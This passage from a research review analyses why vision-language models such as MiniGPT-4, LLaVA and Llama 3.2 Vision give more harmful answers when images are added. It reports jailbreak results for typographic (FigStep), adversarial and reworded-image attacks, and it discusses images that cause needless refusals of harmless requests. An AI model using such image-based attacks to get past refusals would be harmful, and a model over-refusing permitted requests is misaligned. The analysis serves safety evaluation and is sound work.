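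The penalty could reduce the model's ability because it is lower when the image tokens are more alike. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their means plus the spread of each set. For example, if the image tokens are at 3 and 5 on a line and the text is at −1 and 1, the four squared distances are 16, 4, 36 and 16. Their average is 18, which is $4^2$ for the means plus 1 for each spread. The word embeddings are fixed, so training can lower the penalty by moving the image tokens toward the text or by making them more alike. The penalty is lowest when every image token sits exactly at the average word embedding, where it would carry no information about the picture. The captioning loss counteracts this, but the adapter ends up at a compromise between the two. A model that gets less information from an image may also respond less to what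 is in it, including an adversarial pattern.

For LLaVA, where ability scores exist, the average over ten benchmarks fell only slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5, with the largest drop on a test of reading text in pictures. This is evidence against severe blurring of the image in LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 has only 32 image tokens, so it may have been less able to tolerate a loss of image detail.

### How much the corrections recover

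Yang and colleagues also ran CMRM on LLaVA alongside their own method, and CMRM had a much smaller effect than in its original paper. All figures below are for LLaVA-1.5 7B with low-rank changes to its backbone, except those in the last column, which are for Vicuna with no image.

| Test | No correction | CMRM | ReGap | Text-only Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, generated image | 68.1% | 59.7% | 63.2% | 26.1% |
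| Harmful text, web photograph | 68.3% | 53.1% | 52.0% | 26.1% |
| Harmful text, adversarial image | 59.1% | 41.0% | 48.0% | 26.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated image | 31.4% | 30.1% | 29.8% | 2.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, printed words | 30.4% | 32.8% | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 36.4% | 36.8% | 36.4% | 2.6% |
| FigStep | 59.0% | 62.8% | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| Average | 50.4% | 45.2% | 44.8% | 12.4% |

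CMRM lowered the average by only 5.2 points. The average is a slightly unfair measure, because in the last four tests the text is harmless and the harm is in the image. FigStep, for instance, prints the harmful request in the image. Pulling the model's vectors toward those for the text alone can't help in these tests, because a model given only the text should answer it. On FigStep, the correction made the result slightly worse. The out-of-distribution view concerns harmful text that a model would have refused without the image, so the first three tests are the relevant ones.

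On those three, CMRM closed 36% of the gap between LLaVA's unsafe rate and Vicuna's, and ReGap closed 28%. In the experiments of Liu, Shang and colleagues, the same kind of correction closed about 98% of the corresponding gap. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Yang and colleagues took the shift from a separate dataset instead of computing it for each request. Whatever the reason, the shift common to all images explains nearly all of the failure on one set of blunt questions and about a third of it on another.

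When ReGap penalised the gap between images and text in the first three layers of the language model instead of at its input, the unsafe rate on web photographs fell by only 5 points, and on generated images it rose from 68.1% to 70.6%. Penalising the gap in the last layer gave much the same result. If distance from text caused refusals to fail, reducing it inside the model should have helped at least as much as reducing it at the input.

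### Why the error should favour compliance

Distance has no direction. Return to the simple picture in which a model refuses when the margin $m = r \cdot h$ is positive, with $r$ a direction of length one. A shift $s$ changes the margin by

$$r \cdot s = \lVert s \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the shift and the refusal direction. The modality gap may tell us something about the length of $s$, but the effect on refusals depends on the angle too. For a shift in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, the number in Vicuna 7B, the cosine is typically about 1/64 and is as likely to be positive as negative. Unfamiliarity alone would therefore predict small effects that make some models more compliant and others more cautious.

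Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a chat model answers by default and refuses only when something in the input triggers a refusal. If unfamiliar inputs tend not to trigger refusals, the model's errors would lean toward compliance. Testing this requires harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, ran that test on 17 open models, five of them with their reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2 Vision were not among them. Each model received 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without a plain white picture. Write $H$ for the share of harmful requests the model refused and $F$ for the share of harmless ones, and let $z$ convert a share to its position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes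 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two numbers then describe the model:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

The separation $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold $c$ is higher the less the model refuses overall.

Adding the white picture made one version of LLaVA-1.5 much less inclined to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, but barely changed how well it distinguished between them. The model refused 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones when they were given as plain text ($d' = 1.11$, $c = 0.26$). With the white picture, it refused 29.3% and 4.8% ($d' = 1.12$, $c = 1.11$).

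| Setting | Harmful refused, text → blank | Harmless refused, text → blank | Shift toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | +0.48 |
| Pixtral 12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.29 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.4% → 89.6% | 31.5% → 27.8% | −0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | +0.52 |
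| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.69 |

The blank picture clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in ten and looser in seven. The separation $d'$ was lower in eight settings, higher in three and unchanged within the margin of error in eleven. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect, with a correlation of 0.97 across the settings. Neutral filler text of the same length as the image mostly had a much weaker effect or the opposite one, so the longer input doesn't explain the effect.

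These findings support half of the view. Adding any image changes how often the models refuse, and the change comes from the presence of an image rather than from what it shows. The findings count against the other half. If unfamiliar input threw the models off, they should also get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but in most settings they did not, and their errors do not favour compliance overall.

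Studies of internal vectors also disagree about which way images shift a model. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* reports that images push a model's internal vectors toward the side it associates with safe requests, so that it underestimates harm. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, images shifted the vectors toward refusal whether or not the images were safe, most strongly in Gemma 3. Subtracting the average vector for plain coloured pictures removed this shift and let the refusal direction distinguish safe images from unsafe ones again. The shift toward refusal agrees with the stricter thresholds in the table for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, but InternVL's threshold moved the other way.

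The two LLaVA rows suggest that a blank picture's effect depends on whether safety training included images. Both versions have the same design and a trained backbone, and they come from the team that built VLGuard. The Mixed version was trained on VLGuard's safety examples with images and becomes stricter when shown a blank picture, while the Clean version was trained without them and becomes looser. This is roughly what the out-of-distribution view implies if it is extended to safety training that includes images. The presence of a picture becomes a cue, and its effect depends on what the model learned to do when it saw one. Some of the stricter models may well have had safety training with images.

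MiniGPT-4 had no safety training with images, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.8% to 8.8% when a blank image was added, as this view would predict. But in a frozen model, the image's effect as a cue must come from either the adapter's training or the unchanged language model's reaction to unfamiliar vectors. This makes the view hard to distinguish from the idea that the adapter learned to favour compliance. Li, Guo and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 only harmful requests, so their figures can't show whether the blank image made it less likely to refuse in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test both kinds of request on the same frozen model, with a newly initialised adapter and with a trained one.

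## The view that the language model was unsafe to begin with

Forgetting, steering and unfamiliar inputs would each explain how a model stops refusing harmful requests. A simpler view is that many frozen language models rarely refused them in the first place. On this view, a harmful answer to a request with a picture counts as lost safety only if the same language model refuses the same request in text. If it answers the text request too, the remedy is a safer language model.

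Testing this properly means comparing answers request by request. Let $d$ be the share of requests that a model answers harmfully both with and without an image, $a$ the share it answers harmfully only with the image, and $b$ the share it answers harmfully only without it. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\text{text with image}) = d + a, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}(\text{text}) = d + b, \qquad \Delta = a - b.$$

Only $a$ is lost safety. Researchers rarely report it, but Zhang and colleagues counted changes in both directions in their blank-image study. When given a white image, the Clean version of LLaVA, which has a trained backbone, stopped refusing about 14 harmful requests for every one it started refusing.

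Most papers give only the two totals. These still set a limit on the deflationary view, because $d$ can't be larger than the text-only rate:

$$\frac{d}{d+a} \le \frac{\mathrm{ASR}(\text{text})}{\mathrm{ASR}(\text{text with image})}.$$

The ratio on the right is the largest share of the failures with an image that the language model's default behaviour could account for. The view might explain all of these failures if the ratio is near 100%, but it explains almost none of them if the ratio is near zero.

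### What each language model had learned to refuse

| Language model | Used in | Training to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | BLIP-2 | None. Meta trained it only on raw text |
| FlanT5 | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP | None to speak of. Google tuned it to follow instructions on a large collection of language tasks |
| Vicuna | MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP | Second-hand. Its developers tuned LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, refusals included |
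| Llama-2-Chat | A later MiniGPT-4 | Extensive. Meta used written safety examples and then human ratings of safety |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 Vision | Extensive. Meta used safety examples and preference training, and also tried to limit refusals of harmless requests |

The view that the language model was unsafe to begin with is correct for BLIP-2. Neither of its language models had learned to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful answer from BLIP-2 is not evidence that images weaken refusals. The same is true of InstructBLIP when it is built on FlanT5.

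Vicuna is harder to classify as safe or unsafe. In *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) gave several language models 100 harmful instructions in plain text. An early 7-billion-parameter Vicuna complied with 2% of them and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat with none. When they added strings of text optimised against each model, Vicuna complied with 95% and Llama-2-Chat with 23%. Vicuna had evidently learned to refuse direct requests, but its refusals were much easier to overcome than Llama-2-Chat's.

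Tu and colleagues also compared each language model with the LLaVA version built on it, again without images. The early Vicuna's rate rose from 2% to 20%, a later version's from 2% to 6%, and the two larger models' rates didn't change. These rises are forgetting, which can't happen when the language model is frozen.

Vicuna's text-only rate depends heavily on the requests. It was 2% here, 26.1% in tests by Yang and colleagues and 36.5% in tests by Wang and colleagues. A frozen model's failures with images should therefore be compared with a text-only baseline from the same study. Comparisons between language models are more consistent across studies. Qi and colleagues also found that, with an ordinary image, the model built on Llama-2-Chat was far less toxic than those built on Vicuna.

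### MiniGPT-4 on three language models

The most informative test of this view keeps the vision-language design the same and varies the language model. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) did this in *FigStep* with three versions of MiniGPT-4. They asked 500 harmful questions on ten topics, first as text and then with the harmful words in an image. They judged the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts at a question produced a prohibited answer.

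| Language model in MiniGPT-4 | Text only | With image | Rise | Largest share that could be default behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 83.4% | 85.2% | 1.8 points | 98% |
| Vicuna 7B | 50.6% | 68.0% | 17.4 points | 74% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 23.8% | 82.6% | 58.8 points | 29% |

The view that the language model was unsafe to begin with fits the larger Vicuna almost perfectly. That model answered five in six of the harmful questions without any image, so adding one could not raise the failure rate much. The view does not fit Llama-2-Chat, where at least 71% of the failures were on questions that the model had handled safely in text. Meta's safety training greatly reduced failures in text but had almost no effect once the harmful words were in the image.

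The topic of the question also matters. Three of the benchmark's ten topics concern expert advice, such as legal or medical advice, which the usage policies behind the benchmark restrict. The other seven include crime and hate speech. With text alone, the Llama-2-Chat version answered 101 of the 150 questions on expert advice but only 18 of the 350 on the other topics. With images, it answered 144 on expert advice and 269 on the other topics. Default behaviour could therefore account for up to 70% of the failures on expert advice, but no more than 7% of the rest.

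Counting the best of five attempts raises all of these rates. If every attempt at every question had the same independent chance of a harmful answer, 23.8% and 82.6% would correspond to about 5% and 30% per attempt. Questions differ in difficulty, so the true averages per attempt lie between those figures and the published ones, but the rise is large in either case.

Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the deflationary view's criterion. They used the 150 questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which had drawn a harmful answer from the Llama-2-Chat version when asked in text. The model answered 103 of them when the harmful words were in an image. It answered 23 with the adversarial images of Qi and colleagues, which are meant to accompany a request in ordinary text. The best of five text-only jailbreaks got answers to 64, so the model's refusals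 weren't especially secure in text either.

### The MiniGPT-4 results in MM-SafetyBench

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also report a text-only baseline for MiniGPT-4 in *MM-SafetyBench*. They used 1,680 questions in 13 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. They tested three kinds of image: a generated picture of the harmful subject, the key phrase in print, and both together. The overall averages hide two quite different patterns, which the next table shows separately.

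| Categories | Text only | Generated picture | Printed phrase | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on crime, violence, hate and similar harms | 0.7% | 6.5% | 17.3% | 17.9% |
| Five on politics, government and professional advice | 92.8% | 85.5% | 93.9% | 91.2% |
| All 13 | 36.1% | 36.9% | 46.8% | 46.1% |

In the five categories on politics, government and advice, the model answered nearly every question in text alone, and adding images made little difference. For professional advice, the judge counted an answer as unsafe if it lacked a disclaimer, so high unsafe rates in those categories are a poor measure of danger. In the other eight categories, the model was almost perfectly safe in text alone but gave harmful answers to about one question in six when the image contained the printed phrase. Default behaviour could explain at most 4% of the failures with both kinds of image together.

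The 36.9% figure for generated pictures is the average of the paper's own category results. The paper reports 41.8% instead and concludes that generated pictures work better against MiniGPT-4 than against LLaVA-1.5. With the corrected average, generated pictures raised MiniGPT-4's overall rate by less than one percentage point and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model's by more than four.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues don't name the language model in their MiniGPT-4. Its very low rate of unsafe responses to text alone is consistent with Llama-2-Chat, but an early Vicuna was nearly as safe on the blunt requests used by Tu and colleagues. The result is good evidence that a frozen model can fail with images on requests it handles safely in text, but weaker evidence that a well-trained model can fail this way.

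### Models that are too weak to misbehave

An attack fails when the model refuses, and also when the model misunderstands. Let $R$ be the share of requests it refuses, and $u$ the share of the remaining requests to which it gives a usable answer. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = (1-R)\,u.$$

An image can change both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it gives a useful answer when it doesn't refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in text and answers 90% of the rest usefully, for an attack success rate of 9%. With an image, it refuses only 60%, but for half of the rest it describes the picture instead of answering, so the attack success rate is 20%. Refusals fall by 30 points, while the attack success rate rises by only 11.

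A low text-only rate can also be misleading. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, CogVLM's rate rose from 8.2% in text to 87.0% with images, apparently the clearest loss of safety in the study. They describe CogVLM as another frozen model, since its developers trained only a connector and extra modules added to Vicuna's layers. But when they read its text-only answers, most were meaningless. When asked about a hacking technique with no image attached, it replied that the image didn't mention a specific method. Nothing would have led an unmodified Vicuna to mention an image, so something in the setup or in later training must have changed how CogVLM handled text, and the 8.2% doesn't measure how often Vicuna refuses.

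The same problem affects MiniGPT-4 to varying degrees. Many answers from the version built on the smaller Vicuna were meaningless or invented, which probably explains why it reached only 68.0% with images when the other two versions passed 80%. The Llama-2-Chat version seems less affected. As a rough check on fluency, Gong and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to GPT-2, an older language model, where lower scores mean more natural text. The Llama-2-Chat version scored 8.0 in text and 9.5 with images, compared with 30.5 for CogVLM in text, so its low baseline probably does reflect refusals.

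In MM-SafetyBench, the bias probably makes images look less harmful than they are. In one example, MiniGPT-4 responded safely to a text-only request for help with a crime, but only described the picture when the request came with an image. The benchmark counts both responses as safe, so it also reports a refusal rate, the share of responses that begin by declining. No model had both a high refusal rate and a low attack success rate. IDEFICS, an open model in the style of Flamingo, was counted as safe because it wrote irrelevant text.

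More recent benchmarks try to separate safe behaviour from failure to understand. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) scores the basic reliability of a response as well as its risk. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) asks models to identify the evidence that makes a request dangerous or harmless. Across eleven models, the response was right in 27.6% to 52.8% of scenarios, but models also passed a lenient check of the evidence in only 6.1% to 29.3%. Neither approach has yet produced a matched comparison for MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP.

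### Judges that disagree

*Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) scored the same attack on Qwen-VL-Chat in two ways. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 92.7%, and Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify harmful content, gave 14.5%.

Guo and colleagues measured how often these two kinds of judge agree on individual answers. They used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

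where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one calls an answer harmful. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Most of their values were close to zero or negative.

Low kappa values are a less serious problem than they seem, because kappa is bound to be low when one judge is much stricter than the other. With the rates for Qwen-VL-Chat, two unrelated judges would agree on 19.7% of answers. Even if every answer that Llama Guard called harmful also lacked a refusal phrase, the two judges would agree on only 21.8%, and kappa would be 0.03. Kappa can therefore be near zero because phrase matching counts far too many answers as harmful, even when the judges' verdicts are related. Negative values are harder to explain this way.

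Guo and colleagues also demonstrated the weakness of phrase matching directly by telling three models to answer every question and then apologise. The attack success rate on the FigStep benchmark, as measured by phrase matching, fell almost to zero, although apologising after a harmful answer does not make the answer safe.

These disagreements do little to weaken the comparisons above. Gong and colleagues read the answers themselves, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues found GPT-4's verdicts about as good as those of three engineers. The gap between language models also remains large when the judge changes. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Llama Guard judged that one text jailbreak succeeded 1.0% of the time against Llama 2 and 38.0% against Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. Phrase matching gave rates of 25.1% and 99.2%.

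Judges that follow detailed criteria agree much better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two language models using the same criteria agreed on whether a request had been refused in 95.3% of 85,927 cases. The judge Li and Liu used matched human annotators on 92.5% of decisions about ordinary responses, with a kappa of 0.89.

### Changing the words and the image together

When researchers move the harmful part of a request into an image, they usually have to reword the text too, and rewording alone can get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues reworded their questions for all three kinds of image, including the generated pictures, but didn't test the new wording without an image, so their results can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the rewording.

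Gong and colleagues can at least roughly separate them because they ran extra conditions on 50 questions. These are the rates for MiniGPT-4 on Llama-2-Chat.

| | Harmful words in the text | Harmful words in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 18% | 26% |
| Reworded | 30% | 90% |

Rewording alone added 6 harmful answers out of 50, moving the question into the image alone added 4, and doing both added 36. Neither change alone explains the increase, and there is no correct way to divide the 36 answers between them.

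The fairest baseline for the full attack is the reworded text, because it contains the same words. MiniGPT-4's failure rate rose from 30% on that baseline to 90% under the full attack, so default behaviour could explain at most a third of its failures. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has a trained backbone, the rate rose from 60% to 92%, so default behaviour could explain up to two thirds. Fifty questions are too few for precise estimates, but MiniGPT-4 failed on 30 more questions under the full attack than on the baseline.

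### How many comparisons there are

At least four studies have compared a well-trained frozen language model's answers to prompts with images and to text alone, and three found that images led to more harmful answers, which weak starting safety can't explain. Gong and colleagues used images containing harmful words, Li, Guo and colleagues used ordinary images, and Rahmatullaev and colleagues used optimised images on Llama 3.2 Vision. When Li, Guo and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-Chat, default behaviour could explain at most 12% of the failures with a harmful photograph and at most 32% of those with a blank image.

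*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the exception. It added generated pictures to text that was already a jailbreak. MiniGPT-4 on Llama 2 remained robust, while CogVLM's rate rose from 6% to more than 30%. The CogVLM result is somewhat suspect because that model handled text without an image badly in the tests by Gong and colleagues. The MiniGPT-4 result is a counterexample to the idea that any picture weakens a frozen model, although a model that resists a jailbreak in text may be able to weaken somewhat and still resist it.

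Several other results on frozen models lack the text-only baseline needed to test whether the language model was already unsafe. Yang and colleagues didn't test their MiniGPT-4 without an image. *JailBreakV* (2024) tested InstructBLIP on Vicuna with text jailbreaks and four kinds of image, and concluded that the image contributes little. For jailbreaks based on persuasion, however, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with 32.7% of requests paired with natural photographs and 53.5% of those paired with random noise. The image clearly mattered there, but without a text-only condition it is unclear whether the noise weakened the refusals or the photographs diverted the model from the request.

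Research on newer models, with trained backbones, has reopened the question of how much the image matters. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, because a blank image changed refusals in most of their settings. The two papers disagree less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing harmless requests with harmful ones raised Gemma 3's refusal rate by 72 percentage points in plain text, and that adding a white image to the harmful requests raised it by another 16. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found that a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. The text matters more in both cases, but the harmful image still eliminated about one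 in seven of Qwen2.5-VL's refusals, which is a safety problem.

Among the comparisons on well-trained frozen models, only Li, Guo and colleagues added an ordinary image to a plain request without changing the request. The evidence that everyday pictures make such a model less safe therefore comes from one version of MiniGPT-4, which used a language model from 2023 and 32 image tokens.

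## Whether an ordinary image weakens refusals in Llama 3.2 Vision

Llama 3.2 Vision is a good model for checking whether the MiniGPT-4 result holds more widely, because its frozen language model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, had extensive safety training. An optimised image can overcome its refusals. In tests by Rahmatullaev and colleagues, such an image raised the share of unsafe answers from 2.9% to 65%. But in the most direct comparison available for ordinary pictures, adding them to unchanged requests made Llama give fewer harmful answers, although the researchers who ran it concluded that images make Llama less safe.

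### What safety training the adapter received

When a prompt contains only text, Llama 3.2 Vision refuses the same requests as Llama 3.1. Meta trained only the vision encoder and the cross-attention layers, so any refusals it wanted to add for prompts with images had to go into those parts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, as a first precaution, Meta scanned the training images for child abuse material, removed image-text pairs with sexual or violent content, and blurred faces. Meta expected this to make the model safer without making it less helpful. The filtering also left the adapter with few training examples of the kinds of picture that might accompany a harmful request.

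Meta then fine-tuned the version described in July 2024 on questions and answers converted from academic datasets, conversations that annotators wrote about images, and synthetic examples. The preference data consisted of human ratings and of good answers that a language model had edited to add mistakes, such as a wrong object or a faulty calculation. As described, none of this data was about refusing requests.

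Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), reports that the company added "safety mitigation data" during fine-tuning and preference training. The model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, adds that the safety data included both borderline and adversarial prompts and that Meta tried to limit refusals of harmless requests. Neither document gives the number of safety examples or the share that came with images.

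Some of them must have had images if they were to affect the adapter. Given a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, with the language weights $\theta$ fixed and $\phi$ standing for the adapter and encoder, direct preference optimisation minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_{\theta,\phi}(y^+ \mid x, t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, t)} - \beta \log\frac{p_{\theta,\phi}(y^- \mid x, t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x, t)}\right),$$

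where $x$ is the image, $t$ the text, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ an earlier copy of the model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. If $y^+$ is a refusal, training changes $\phi$ to make the refusal more likely. But without an image the software bypasses the adapter, no probability in the formula depends on $\phi$, and the example teaches the adapter nothing. In a model with a trained backbone, the same text-only example would still change the language model.

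Some evidence suggests that the training worked. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a broad benchmark of safety and trustworthiness, asked models to infer age, ethnicity and similar attributes from selfies and identity photographs. Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o refused. Meta describes specific measures against identifying people in images, and a text-only model is never given photographs to analyse, so the refusals probably came at least partly from training the new parts. However, Llama 3.1 may already have tended to refuse to guess people's ethnicity.

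The order of training may also have helped. For the 11-billion-parameter model, Meta used about 245,000 GPU-hours to pre-train the vision parts and 1,120 for all later training, which is less than half of one percent of the total. The adapter worked with a chat model only in that later stage. A base model seldom apologises, so pre-training probably did not teach Llama's adapter to suppress apologies. MiniGPT-4's linear layer trained with a chat model from the first step. If this conjecture is right, the two frozen models would behave differently even if neither had seen any safety data.

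### Seven kinds of picture

*Multimodal Safety Is Asymmetric* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the PolyJailbreak attack. Before building the attack, the team tested ordinary images on Llama 3.2 Vision. They wrote 400 harmful requests, 50 in each of eight categories, and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with a request for one that tests how robust software is. They gave Llama each harmful request alone and then with seven kinds of image.

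| Image added to the harmful request | Harmful answers | Change from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.25% | |
| Blank white | 15.00% | −9.25 points |
| Harmful words in print | 3.50% | −20.75 points |
| Harmful picture from the same category | 11.75% | −12.50 points |
| Harmless picture from the same category | 8.25% | −16.00 points |
| White with noise | 6.00% | −18.25 points |
| Harmful words in print, with noise | 5.75% | −18.50 points |
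| Harmful picture from the same category, with noise | 8.75% | −15.50 points |
| Answered under at least one of these conditions | 34.25% | |

Every kind of image lowered the rate for Llama 3.2 Vision. On the same requests, LLaVA's rate rose from 37% with text alone to between 63% and 76.5% with images.

The content of the image affected Llama's responses. Printing the harmful words in the image had the strongest protective effect, perhaps because the model then received the warning signs twice. Noise also had an effect. The rate was 15% with a plain white image and 6% with a noisy white one, though the two are equally meaningless. A blank image is therefore a poor stand-in for images in general on this model.

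Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that images trigger and amplify jailbreaks in both models. For Llama, they support this by comparing the text-only rate with the 34.25% in the last row. (They average each figure with the result from a version of the test that put emoji in the requests, which gives a rise from 21.13% to 32.5%.) But the last row counts a request if Llama answered it harmfully under any condition, including text alone, so it can't be lower than the text-only rate even if every image makes the model safer.

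In whole numbers, Llama answered 97 of the 400 requests in text and 137 under at least one condition, so 40 requests succeeded only with an image. Each of them had seven extra chances. If the 303 requests that failed in text each had an independent 2% chance of success with each image, about 40 would succeed at least once, because

$$303 \times (1 - 0.98^7) \approx 40.$$

A rate that low is enough to produce the whole increase over many attempts. Asking the same questions seven more times in plain text might also have produced much of the increase, if the model's output varied randomly between attempts.

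Given the total, the white image can have led Llama to give harmful answers to at most 40 requests that it had handled safely in text. Llama gave only 60 harmful answers with the image, compared with 97 in text, so the image must have prevented at least 37. Even in the least favourable case, with 40 harmful answers added and 77 prevented, the imbalance is too large to be chance.

These results go against the original out-of-distribution view, which predicts that any image should weaken refusals learned from text. They are compatible with the version in which an image acts as a cue whose effect depends on training, because Llama's adapter was trained on safety data. They also do not rule out the view that the language model was unsafe to begin with. The text-only rate is higher than the rate with any single kind of image, so the model's default behaviour could explain all the failures in each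 image condition, though not the 40 requests in the combined total.

Llama's text-only rate of harmful answers, 24.25%, is surprisingly high, given the 2.9% that Rahmatullaev and colleagues found with other requests and another judge. Some of the 97 answers may have been to mild requests, or a strict judge may have counted borderline answers as harmful. The table also lists harmful answers, not refusals. Because Llama is fluent, the drop probably reflects more refusals, but Llama could also have talked about the picture and neglected the request.

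### Why a blurred distinction need not mean more harmful answers

Wang and colleagues also looked at how images affected the separation between harmful and harmless requests inside each model. They took the internal vectors five layers from the end and calculated what they call the cluster separation ratio:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1 - \cos(\mu_{\text{harmful}},\, \mu_{\text{harmless}})}{\bar{d}}$$

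Each $\mu$ is the centre of one group of requests, the numerator is the cosine distance between the two centres, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance within a group. The ratio is high when the two groups are tight and far apart, and low when they are close together, spread out, or both.

| Model | Backbone | Text alone | With a white image | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Frozen | 1.88 | 0.93 | 51% |
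| LLaVA | Trained | 0.45 | 0.34 | 24% |

Wang and colleagues say these figures suggest that the frozen design shields Llama from interference by the image. Llama does keep the two groups further apart, since its ratio with the white image is still twice LLaVA's ratio without one. But the image cut Llama's ratio by half and LLaVA's by a quarter, so Llama lost more separation in both relative and absolute terms. Its high ratio probably comes more from the safety training of Llama 3.1 than from the frozen design.

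The reduction in Llama is fairly easy to interpret because image tokens can't dilute the measurement the way they can in LLaVA-style models. The cross-attention layers must therefore have changed the text's vectors.

The white image shifted Llama's representations a great deal, yet Llama gave fewer harmful answers. These findings are compatible because how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests is different from how readily it refuses. In a simplified example, each request has a refusal margin, Llama refuses when the margin is positive, and every safe response counts as a refusal. The margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful-answer rate of 24.25% then puts the average harmful request at a margin of 0.70. If the average harmless request is 3 units lower, at −2.30, Llama refuses about 1% of harmless requests.

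If the image halves the separation to 1.5 units while harmful answers fall to 15%, the harmful requests must average 1.04 and the harmless ones −0.46, and the model refuses about 32% of the harmless requests. The original separation of 3 units is invented, and the cluster ratio doesn't convert directly into margins. But the example shows how an image could make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and still reduce its harmful answers, while causing many needless refusals.

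The 400 harmless requests could test this. Wang and colleagues used them to measure the separation, but their table of outcomes covers only the harmful requests. If a white image made Llama refuse many more of the harmless requests, its improved safety would come from general caution, as Zhang and colleagues found for some newer models. If it didn't, the halved ratio would matter little for refusals, because the harmful and harmless requests would have moved closer together only in directions that don't affect whether the model refuses.

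Outside refusals, an image can make this language model less sensitive to how many people a choice would save or sacrifice. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision dilemmas in which it could sacrifice some people to save others. In text, the probability that it chose to act rose from about 0.1 when acting would save one person and sacrifice ten to about 0.6 when acting would save ten and sacrifice one. When an image contained both the scene and its description, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers.

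Poor reading doesn't explain the change, since every model tested could transcribe the text in the images with over 95% similarity. The extra detail in the scene doesn't explain it either. When the models first wrote out what the image contained and then decided from that text, most of them behaved much as they had with the original description. With images, LLaVA-1.6 also became insensitive to the numbers, but its probability of acting went to nearly 1, so the images pushed the two models toward different answers.

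### Safest in one benchmark and least safe in another

Two larger benchmarks appear to give conflicting results for Llama 3.2 Vision. In MMDT, Xu and colleagues gave each model 1,170 test inputs of three kinds. Some had the harmful instruction printed in the image, some replaced the sensitive object in the text with an illustration, and some used images designed as jailbreaks. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

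| Model | Printed instruction | Illustrated object | Jailbreak image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 33.1% | 10.8% | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| InternVL2 | 73.6% | 37.7% | 15.6% | 42.3% |
| Mini-InternVL | 46.7% | 51.7% | 33.3% | 43.9% |
| CogVLM | 61.0% | 69.5% | 43.1% | 57.9% |
| LLaVA on Vicuna | 72.1% | 74.6% | 39.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 11.0% | 6.9% | 8.9% |

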